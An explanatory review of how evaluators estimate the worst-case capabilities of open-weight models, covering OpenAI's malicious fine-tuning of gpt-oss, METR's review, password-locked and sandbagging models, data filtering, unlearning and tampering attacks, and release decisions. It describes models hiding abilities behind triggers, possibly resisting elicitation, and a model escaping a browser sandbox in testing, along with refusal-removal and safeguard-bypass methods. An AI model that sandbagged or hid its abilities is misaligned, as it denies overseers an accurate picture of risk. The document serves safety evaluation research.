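Workflow refinement raised the share of challenges solved from 55.0% to 63.3%, which is a gain of 8 percentage points, a relative gain of 15%, or a 19% cut in failures. The unmodified agent solves 68% of the challenges when it has two tries, so the new workflow helps less than one extra try would. The gain still matters against a target that allows only one try.

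Wei and colleagues didn't measure how the score rises with training compute, so converting their result into compute requires an assumption. If ten times the compute would add 10 points to the score, the new workflow is equivalent to using about 6.8 times the compute. If it would add 20 points, the workflow is equivalent to about 2.6 times.

| Result | Scores | Points | Relative gain | Errors removed |
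|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of raw GPT-4 | 5% to 30% | 25 | 500% | 26% |
| METR's additions to GPT-4 | 30% to 38% | 8 | 27% | 11% |
| Workflow refinement, one attempt | 55.0% to 63.3% | 8 | 15% | 19% |
| Ten plain attempts | 58.1% to 80.6% | 22 | 39% | 54% |

Relative gains make improvements from a low starting score look very large. OpenAI's training multiplied the raw model's score by six, yet the model still failed 70% of the tasks. When the starting score is zero, as it was for the released gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response, the relative gain is undefined. The share of errors removed makes improvements from a high starting score look large instead. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the failures, although the relative gain is only 6%.

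Compute-equivalent gains can be very large when more pre-training hardly helps with a task. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of more than 3,900-fold for the training that made GPT-3 follow instructions. The same training produced a gain of more than 130-fold on some other language tests and no gain on many others.

A modest change in success rate can also produce a large change in time horizon. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. Raising its success rate by 28 points at every length would then extend its horizon by 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold, the same as the change from 2 hours to 14. If the success rate fell by only 5 points per doubling, a 14-point increase would have the same effect.

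Irregular proposes cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If cost is proportional to tokens, each longer run costs 25 times as much but is only six times as likely to succeed, so each success costs about four times as much. An adversary would do better to repeat the short runs, except on tasks that the model can solve only in a long one. AISI found that the models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

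All of these measures depend on D, and readers often can't tell how researchers obtained it. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the main results. OpenAI did not publish what its fine-tuning runs cost, so the budget given for gpt-oss is the one it assumed the adversary would have. The 72-point figure comes from the unofficial readings of OpenAI's charts.

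| Study | Model | Starting point | Method | Budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 0% on Gryphon Free Response, because of refusals | Anti-refusal training, browser, biology training | Seven figures in dollars | About 72 points |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | No refusals on professional hacking challenges | Reinforcement learning with a terminal and browser | Seven figures in dollars | Within the margin of error |
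| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.1%, one attempt | Ten plain attempts | Under 8 GPU-hours | 22 points |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.0%, one attempt | Workflow refinement, still one attempt | Under 8 GPU-hours | 8 points |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.0%, one attempt | Self-training, still one attempt | 7.1 GPU-hours (5 passes) | Slightly negative |
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4, raw | 5% | OpenAI's own training | Not public | 26 points |
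| METR, 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 | 30% | Tools, prompts, choice of eight actions per step | 500,000 tokens per task | 8 points, not significant |
| METR, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | METR's usual scaffolds | The developers' own scaffolds | 8 and 16 million tokens per task | None detected |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six closed models | Humanity's Last Exam, 64,000 tokens | More tokens and repeated answers | 5 million tokens per attempt | 11.9 points |
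| AISI | Best models on narrow hacking tasks | Horizon of about 2 hours, 2.5 million tokens | More tokens | 50 million tokens per task | Horizon of about 14 hours |
| Davidson and colleagues | Various, up to 2023 | Models without the technique | Tools, prompting, scaffolds, selection, better data | Fine-tuning usually under 1% of training cost | Mostly over 5 times the training compute |

The gap is large where a specific obstacle lowered the score and the adversary could remove it. The obstacle was refusals on Gryphon Free Response, a lack of instruction training for raw GPT-4, and a 64,000-token limit on Humanity's Last Exam. The small models in the earlier security studies also fit this pattern, as several of them initially failed at output formats or basic tool use.

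Spending more money doesn't reliably produce a larger gap. Ten cheap attempts at high-school challenges gained 22 points, while a training run designed to imitate a million-dollar adversary gained almost nothing on professional challenges.

Heavily trained models seem to gain less from further tuning and new scaffolds. METR's results for GPT-4, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 suggest this, as does the hacking run on gpt-oss. OpenAI expected the same for AI research skills but didn't test this by fine-tuning.

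There are two exceptions to this pattern. Xiaomi's broad reinforcement learning still added 14 points to its larger model on long software tasks, so training can still improve a capable model if it is broad enough. In AISI's tests, the newest models gained the most from larger token budgets. Good training may remove the simple mistakes that used to end a run early, which would make extra running time more valuable. An evaluator who finds that fine-tuning adds little to a strong model could therefore still miss a large gain from running it for longer.

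The evidence for the pattern is also indirect, because no study cited here applied the same elicitation to one model at several stages of training. METR's work on GPT-4 comes closest, but it changed the elicitation method as well as the model.

This evidence doesn't support a single figure for the typical elicitation gap. The results range from a slight loss to a gain of about 72 points, and gpt-oss-120b alone had a 72-point gap on one test and no detectable gap on another.

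## Why the measured ceiling may be too low

OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on most of the company's own tests, but a team with more time, better data or outside help might get more capability out of the same weights. Wallace and colleagues say their study may have fallen short in several ways. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. The hacking set, for example, had plenty of cryptography challenges but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to a program's maker. The browser and terminal setups were basic. The team also did no further pre-training. It thought that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might bring gains beyond those from reinforcement learning, because many harmful capabilities depend on combining facts about the world.

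But OpenAI also had advantages that few adversaries could match, such as the training software and browsing data behind its commercial products. A criminal group with the same budget would probably have achieved less. The limits on data and time therefore probably make the estimate too low mainly for expert teams that can keep working for months.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers read an early draft whose results came from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, received unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the team for an hour. OpenAI took their comments into account when it later ran the gpt-oss experiments.

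METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It counts the ones OpenAI implemented as follows:

| Kind of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| More tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None recommended | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 (partly addressed) | 1 of 3 |

The last column adds up to eight, but METR also writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. According to OpenAI's model card, all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests.

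Several of the changes improved the estimate. OpenAI added the protocol-debugging data and the extra debugging test described earlier, specified the resources it assumed the adversary had, and showed how gpt-oss scored with only its refusals removed. METR had also asked for charts showing how biology and cyber scores rise with more computation. It credits OpenAI with providing them for one test, while OpenAI says it added them for both domains. The published study does include a pass@k chart for the hacking challenges.

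OpenAI's refusal to publish its thresholds makes it harder to judge how much an underestimate would matter. On the unofficial readings, the fine-tuned model scored about 28% on ProtocolQA. The estimate would have to be about 26 points too low to change the verdict on that test if the threshold were the 54% expert baseline, but only about seven points too low if it were 35%. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds that don't change with each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that they share any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

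METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. Its discussion of the thresholds had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published study, and OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because the company treats drafts as confidential. Readers therefore can't find out what changed regarding the thresholds, the point where METR was least satisfied.

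One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI declined was to apply best-of-N scaffolding to all its evaluations. The company said it had done some of this work elsewhere in the study and expected to gain little more by rerunning everything. Its experiments with internal best-of-k and voting only modestly support that expectation, because neither used a separate judge to choose among finished attempts.

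### Tests with a known answer

Evaluators can't normally check an estimate of the ceiling, because nobody knows the true figure. Researchers have got around this by hiding an ability in a model on purpose and seeing whether fine-tuning brings it back. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the better performance without using the password. The share recovered is

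(score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 percentage points the researchers hid, or 80%.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single correct worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Examples from one subject also tended to unlock performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

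Examples from a less capable model, Llama 7B, were much less useful, however many the researchers used. Locked models trained on them performed better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

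They also tried reward-based training, for cases where evaluators can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and learning from the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining programming errors. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the subject, so there were too few right answers to reinforce.

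These locks might have been easy to undo because the researchers added them to finished models by fine-tuning. To check, they trained some very small models from scratch with the lock built in. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

In a later, harder test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built two models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated a related 8-billion-parameter model unless they received a trigger. One hid its ability on a wide range of tasks, and the other only on hacking challenges. A second team had to find these two among five models. After 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly. With training and another 80 person-hours, it got two right.

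Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example of the tested task restored the full performance of both models. The second team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, but the researchers confirmed the result afterwards. On those challenges, the trigger raised the model's score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. Training on one example also improved some ordinary models by about ten points on particular tests. Such gains make it harder to identify which models have hidden abilities, but an evaluator estimating a ceiling needs to find them.

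Anti-refusal training raised neither model's score and reduced performance on most tasks, though Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers had succeeded with it, often using data closer to the test. Training on a different task worked well for the model that hid its abilities broadly, but not for the one that hid only its hacking ability. An evaluator who only removes refusals could therefore miss a hidden ability.

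These results are fairly reassuring about OpenAI's biology run, which removed refusals and also trained the model on tasks close to the tests. They are less reassuring about tasks that no available expert or model can demonstrate, because evaluators then have to rely on reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

Both studies also used artificial locks, on tasks that mostly had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked this way may be easier to recover than abilities hidden in other ways. A model might also resist training meant to reveal its abilities. Even recovering all of a model's existing abilities would not show what tools or a very long training run could add, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge.

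### Missing knowledge

Some abilities may be absent rather than hidden, because the developer removed the relevant text before training. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology documents out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. An adversary could try to put this knowledge back.

Wallace and colleagues found little sign that halving the biology data had mattered, since gpt-oss scored about the same in biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. The two models were also similar on general tests, so gpt-oss's biology score was about what one would expect. The team suggests that an adversary may therefore gain little quickly from extra pre-training on biology. That is a reasonable inference about ordinary biology text, but the comparison tested the effect of having less of it, and the team also names the hazardous documents as a possible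 source of further gains.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers remove dangerous material much more thoroughly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the data, and others on none of the documents that a filter had flagged as possibly related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored no better than chance on a test of threat-related knowledge when the questions did not list the possible answers.

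The researchers then fine-tuned the models on threat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than models with safeguards added after pre-training. Other researchers have usually been able to undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of fine-tuning. It is about 0.05% of the tokens used in the models' original training. OpenAI assumed an adversary who could use roughly a quarter of the computation that went into gpt-oss. The computing cost of a longer attack is unlikely to stop anyone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts a single adversarial fine-tuning run at about $50, based on how long another team's runs took.

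Good data is probably a bigger obstacle. Creating WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests used in these experiments, cost more than $200,000, according to O'Brien and colleagues. WMDP is also a fairly harmless substitute for the data an adversary would need. They suggest that collecting suitable data could cost an adversary tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert work. That would stop a hobbyist, but not an adversary that had a seven-figure budget and could find the experts.

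Filtering gave much less protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which let the filtered models do well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up, largely prevented this. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage. Because gpt-oss can use a browser, removing documents from its training data offers little protection if the same information is easy to find online.

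Filtering had less encouraging results with Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data to limit what the model could do with them. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 such viruses. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not seen than both the original model and a version fine-tuned on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

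The fine-tuned model could also partly identify which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although its fine-tuning data included no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one escape variant and one other variant, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time. Fine-tuning had restored some of the missing ability, but the result was still weak.

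The text and DNA studies agree that leaving data out doesn't make a model permanently safe, and that an adversary needs relevant data to reverse the effect. They differ on how well filtering holds up, perhaps partly because the models had to learn different things. Evo 2's original training data included bacteriophages, as *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes, so it may already have known general patterns that carry over to other viruses. A specific fact about a laboratory method is harder to infer from unrelated text. The studies also used different tests. The text test measures knowledge through questions and the DNA test measures how well a model predicts sequences, so a modest improvement in prediction doesn't contradict strong resistance on a knowledge test.

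OpenAI's result is compatible with both. Halving a large body of biology text still leaves many descriptions of most facts, while a strict filter may leave none. How much a developer removes, and how easily an adversary can find it again, probably matter more than whether the developer filtered at all. OpenAI did not try restoring the hazardous documents, so its estimate for gpt-oss does not rule out that an adversary could make the model more capable by doing so.

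### Help from a stronger model

An adversary may also be able to improve an open model by training it on harmless answers from a stronger, closed one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, measured this on eight tasks in a hazardous area of chemistry. They expressed the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

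(fine-tuned model − original open model) / (stronger model − original open model)

Kaunismaa and colleagues recovered about 39% of the performance gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. For comparison, if an open model scores 30 and a stronger one 80, recovering 40% of the gap would bring the open model to 50. The researchers started with a version of Llama that already had its refusals disabled, so the gain reflects better answers rather than greater willingness to answer.

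Stronger closed models and more training data produced larger gains. The gain was much smaller when the data came from more distant subjects, such as general science or engineering. Training directly on harmful answers still worked better, so the closed model's safeguards made the adversary's task harder but did not prevent a substantial improvement.

The 39% figure depends on how well the researchers could judge the answers, because a single mistake can make a long chemical procedure useless. They had another language model compare each answer with reference answers, part by part. This method agreed with human experts about which answer was better 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a simpler method that counted technical keywords. It also lowered the score for 51% of planted mistakes, compared with 10.5% for keyword counting. Because even the better method missed about half of the planted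 mistakes, some of the apparent improvement may not have made the answers more useful in practice.

Imitating a predecessor of o3 did not improve gpt-oss's performance on hacking challenges, perhaps because the predecessor was too little ahead of it. Even o3 led by only three points on the professional challenges, so recovering 40% of that lead, the rate seen in chemistry, would add just over one point, which is too little to measure reliably. At the same rate, imitating a model 40 points ahead could add 16 points. The rate may not carry over from chemistry to hacking, but better closed models could raise the ceiling of weights that people downloaded long before. An evaluation from August 2025 could not have included closed models released since then, which adversaries can now imitate.

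An adversary can also use a closed model for the questions it will answer and an open model for the ones it refuses. One reviewer recommended that OpenAI estimate the combined performance. OpenAI declined because, except on Gryphon Free Response, its closed models already answered almost all the harmless questions it used as stand-ins for dangerous work. Testing the combination on those questions would therefore have shown little. But closed models are much more likely to refuse real malicious requests, and access to gpt-oss would help an adversary most with those. Harmless test questions can't measure that benefit.

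### Combining several methods

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of method. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology, using eight unlearning methods, and saved several versions at different stages, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

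The original model scored 70% on the biology questions in WMDP, where random guessing would give 25%. The table shows the percentage scores of five of the unlearned models before any attack and after the most successful attack of each type.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26 | 34 | 57 |
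| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the model unlearned with Representation Rerouting knew almost nothing about the subject. Modifying the model brought its score back to 66%, close to its score before unlearning. Fine-tuning could undo even the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. The model trained with Tamper Attack Resistance seems to be an exception, but it had lost much of its ability to write fluently, so its low score partly reflects general damage.

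Fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more capability than the strongest prompt attacks. An adversary can fine-tune an open model, but fine-tuning is also useful for testing closed models because it gives a cautious estimate of what a prompt attack that nobody has invented yet might achieve.

Adding similar methods helps less because they tend to succeed and fail on the same models. In this study, three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so the attacks provided far fewer than 11 independent checks. An evaluator with limited time will usually learn more from a different kind of attack than from another version of one already tried. *TamperBench* makes this easier because it includes attacks on both weights and internal activity.

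Evaluators also need to try methods together. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, some models withstood a good deal of fine-tuning and some withstood a prompt containing the answer, but none withstood the two combined. An evaluator who tested each attack only separately and took the higher score would have set the ceiling too low.

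## How the estimate is used in decisions to release a model

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can check whether the estimated ceiling is below a level of capability it considers dangerous (an absolute comparison). It can also use the estimate to check how much the model would add to what people can already get elsewhere (a marginal comparison).

Write E for the best score the evaluators reached, T for the danger threshold, and m for a safety margin that allows for whatever they missed. The model passes the absolute comparison if

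E + m < T

The marginal comparison concerns the difference between two ceilings:

marginal capability = C_new − C_old

where C_new is the new model's ceiling and C_old is the highest ceiling among models already available. Marginal risk is the extra harm that this difference makes possible.

Comparing a model with a capability threshold can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with other open models. A model above the threshold adds little to what an adversary can do if an equally capable one is already public, while a model far below the threshold may still be much better than any other open model. OpenAI made both comparisons for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say they emphasized the comparison with other open models more than in earlier OpenAI releases, because the company has no meaningful way to intervene once the weights are released.

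### o3 as the reference point

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded, according to the model card, that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own training software. OpenAI keeps its threshold scores private, so outsiders can follow the reasoning only by comparing the model with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on average, so gpt-oss should be below High too.

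This argument depends on the earlier verdict on o3 being right and on the tests covering the skills that matter. OpenAI considered o3 well below High in cybersecurity, so a moderate underestimate of gpt-oss would not change that verdict. In biology, o3 was close to the threshold, which left less room for error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a safety margin into thresholds because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Outsiders can't tell how large a margin OpenAI allowed.

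Wallace and colleagues also used o3 in the marginal comparison. They treated a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an adversary could already get from closed models by jailbreaking them or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. On that view, a weaker open model adds little. But an adversary using o3 would have to get past its safeguards without losing access, whereas a user of gpt-oss has no account that OpenAI can close. Two models with equal scores may therefore not be equally useful to an adversary.

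The study was only one input to OpenAI's decision. Wallace and colleagues say that the company also considers threat models and safeguards. METR reviewed the study's method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### The open-weight rivals

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, though often by a small margin. It scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser on SecureBio's tests. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other models. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

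OpenAI's two documents support this conclusion with different comparisons. The paper compares the rivals with the released gpt-oss without a browser, and finds that on most tests at least one rival scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This comparison is closer to what someone would gain by downloading gpt-oss and using it unchanged. The introduction to the model card says that on most tests an existing model came near the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss, which is a stronger claim because it concerns the worst case.

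Neither document includes such a comparison for cybersecurity. The model card's question about advancing the frontier covers only biology, and the paper's cybersecurity tests included only one other model, o3. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rests on the absolute comparison in cybersecurity and on both comparisons in biology.

The team did not fine-tune the rivals, so it compared the elicited score of gpt-oss with their default scores. Writing D_old for the best rival's default score, the error in the measured difference is

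(E − D_old) − (C_new − C_old) = (C_old − D_old) − (C_new − E)

The first bracket on the right is the capability an adversary could still add to the rival. The second is the capability the evaluators failed to elicit from the new model. If the first is larger, the comparison overstates how dangerous the new model is relative to the rival. Suppose the new model scores 50 after fine-tuning and has a ceiling of 55, while the rival scores 40 by default and has a ceiling of 52. The measured difference is then 10 points, while the difference between the ceilings is 3.

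This is probably the usual direction of the error, and Wallace and colleagues expect most differences in setup to favour gpt-oss, but it isn't guaranteed. If the rival's ceiling were only 42 and the new model's were 65, the true difference would be 23 points. The team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to get some idea of what a browser could add to a rival. That test covers only one method on one rival, so the ceilings of the three models remain unknown.

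Scores also leave out how easy a model is to use. Wallace and colleagues say they did not count how easy the model is to fine-tune and run, or how often it makes false statements. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to its model card, so it could be used by people who can't run a larger model with the same score.

### How small steps add up

If developers judge each model only by its marginal improvement over the best open model, they can approve every release in a series that ends above the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, the best open model scores 40, and developers regard an improvement of 3 points as insignificant. Seven releases, each 3 points better than the last, bring the score to 61, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

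Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not reach High or Critical without any clear jump. Stelling and colleagues see a related danger in several of the 12 company policies they reviewed, which measure risk relative to competitors and so could let standards weaken across companies over time.

The baseline can move within weeks, so a release that would have advanced the frontier in one month may match an existing model in the next. For example, SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking for the gpt-oss study because both models came out after it had finished its analysis.

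It can help to express marginal risk as time. If the best open models gain 2 points a month on some test, releasing a model that is 4 points ahead brings that ability forward by about two months. Whether this matters depends on what defenders would have done with the two months. A developer can also measure against a fixed date, so that the baseline doesn't move as other models improve. OpenAI does this in its definition of High capability in biology, which compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. Later releases therefore can't make the standard easier to meet.

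### What other developers tested

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports at least briefly mentioned selecting training data for safety, only the gpt-oss report covered modified versions of the model, and none described a staged release. Developers may have done work that they did not report.

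Meta chose not to include such tests when it released Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and analyses code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM's default performance with that of three other open models, including gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b partly because it added little to the existing frontier, and Meta then used it as part of the baseline for CWM.

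Meta made some effort to draw out each model's abilities. It used developers' recommended settings, allowed long outputs, tried several prompts and reported the best results. On the agentic hacking tests, it gave each model ten attempts at every task.

| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Hack The Box practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
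| Meta's own software-exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous cyber knowledge, % correct | 63.6 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 70.5 |

Meta concluded from these results and similar ones in biology that CWM posed a "moderate" risk and added none beyond what was already in the ecosystem. The models' complete failure on the practice machines is useful evidence about the absolute level of risk, because Meta gave them the correct result whenever they failed an intermediate step. The evidence about how much risk CWM adds is weaker. With 40 challenges, the 95% margin of error on a score of 25% is about 13 percentage points, or five challenges. A test this small will often show no significant difference between two models even if one is clearly better.

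Default scores may also understate some models' capabilities more than others'. Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes explained in general terms how to solve a challenge without attempting it, and suggests that this may have contributed to its score of zero on the hardest Cybench challenges. Wallace and colleagues had reported that gpt-oss never refused their hacking tasks, so a count of outright refusals could miss this behaviour. If one model fails to attempt tasks more often than another, their default scores are a poor guide to which would be more capable after fine-tuning.

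Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed the malicious user was not an expert in developing language models. But a user who can't fine-tune a model can often download a version that someone else has modified. Meta's framework also covers the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled actors, who could presumably hire an expert. The company says it intends to explore malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

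CWM solved as many Cybench challenges as Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. CWM is far smaller, so it may make the same skill available to more people.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes an adversarial fine-tuning study meant to draw out the worst-case capabilities of its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It also describes internal tests and testing by four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

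This is again mainly an argument about marginal risk, but Thinking Machines says that not advancing the frontier is "important but not sufficient" for a release. It also considered some factors that test scores leave out, namely whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its accessibility or the ease of customising it could make harmful abilities easier to use.

Governments have tested some open models themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, describes the release of the weights as upcoming. A developer can still act on results that arrive before the weights are public, although 11 days leaves little time for a long fine-tuning study.

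### Company policies and legal duties

Companies agree more on matching tests to the adversary than on who the adversary is. OpenAI assumed an expert team with a large budget when it tested gpt-oss, while Meta assumed a user without expertise in language models. Each tested roughly what its assumed adversary could do, so the choice of adversary largely determined how hard the company tried to draw out its model's capabilities.

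The published policies rarely contain enough detail for outsiders to challenge such choices. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

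Two laws make such policies more than voluntary. One is the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Under the Code as published in July 2025, signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk, using methods that include fine-tuning. A signatory would find it hard to justify testing only the default version of an open-weight model.

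California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies also have a reason to avoid specific promises about elicitation, because a vague policy may be harder to violate than a precise one.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for voluntary review of models before release. CTC at West Point, a centre that studies terrorism, calls on developers to test models before open release for resistance to "abliteration", which removes refusals by editing the weights. It notes that developers now measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves. A resistance test would be a useful addition, but it doesn't measure what the model can do without its refusals.

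### The reference points in late 2026

In February 2026, six months after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the next level up. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
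- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a protected web browser and ran commands on the host computer. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the 2025 study, neither o3 nor the fine-tuned gpt-oss could complete any of five simulated networks without hints.

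OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

Open models are only months behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer figure applied to OpenAI's first High model, open models with similar hacking skills would have appeared between June and September 2026. Open models that match Astra would follow between January and April 2027.

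These dates are rough, because AISI's tests do not correspond to OpenAI's thresholds and the gap may change. The joint British and American assessment found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. On one simulated network attack, according to TechInformed, the leading American models got to step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 stopped at step 17 and GLM-5.2 at step 11. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step numbers understate the remaining gap. But GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity as recently as June.

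In biology, o3 is also an old reference point. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's newer model, including one without biological safeguards. SecureBio found that the model was highly capable, but that changes from its predecessors were mixed and there was no distinct jump.

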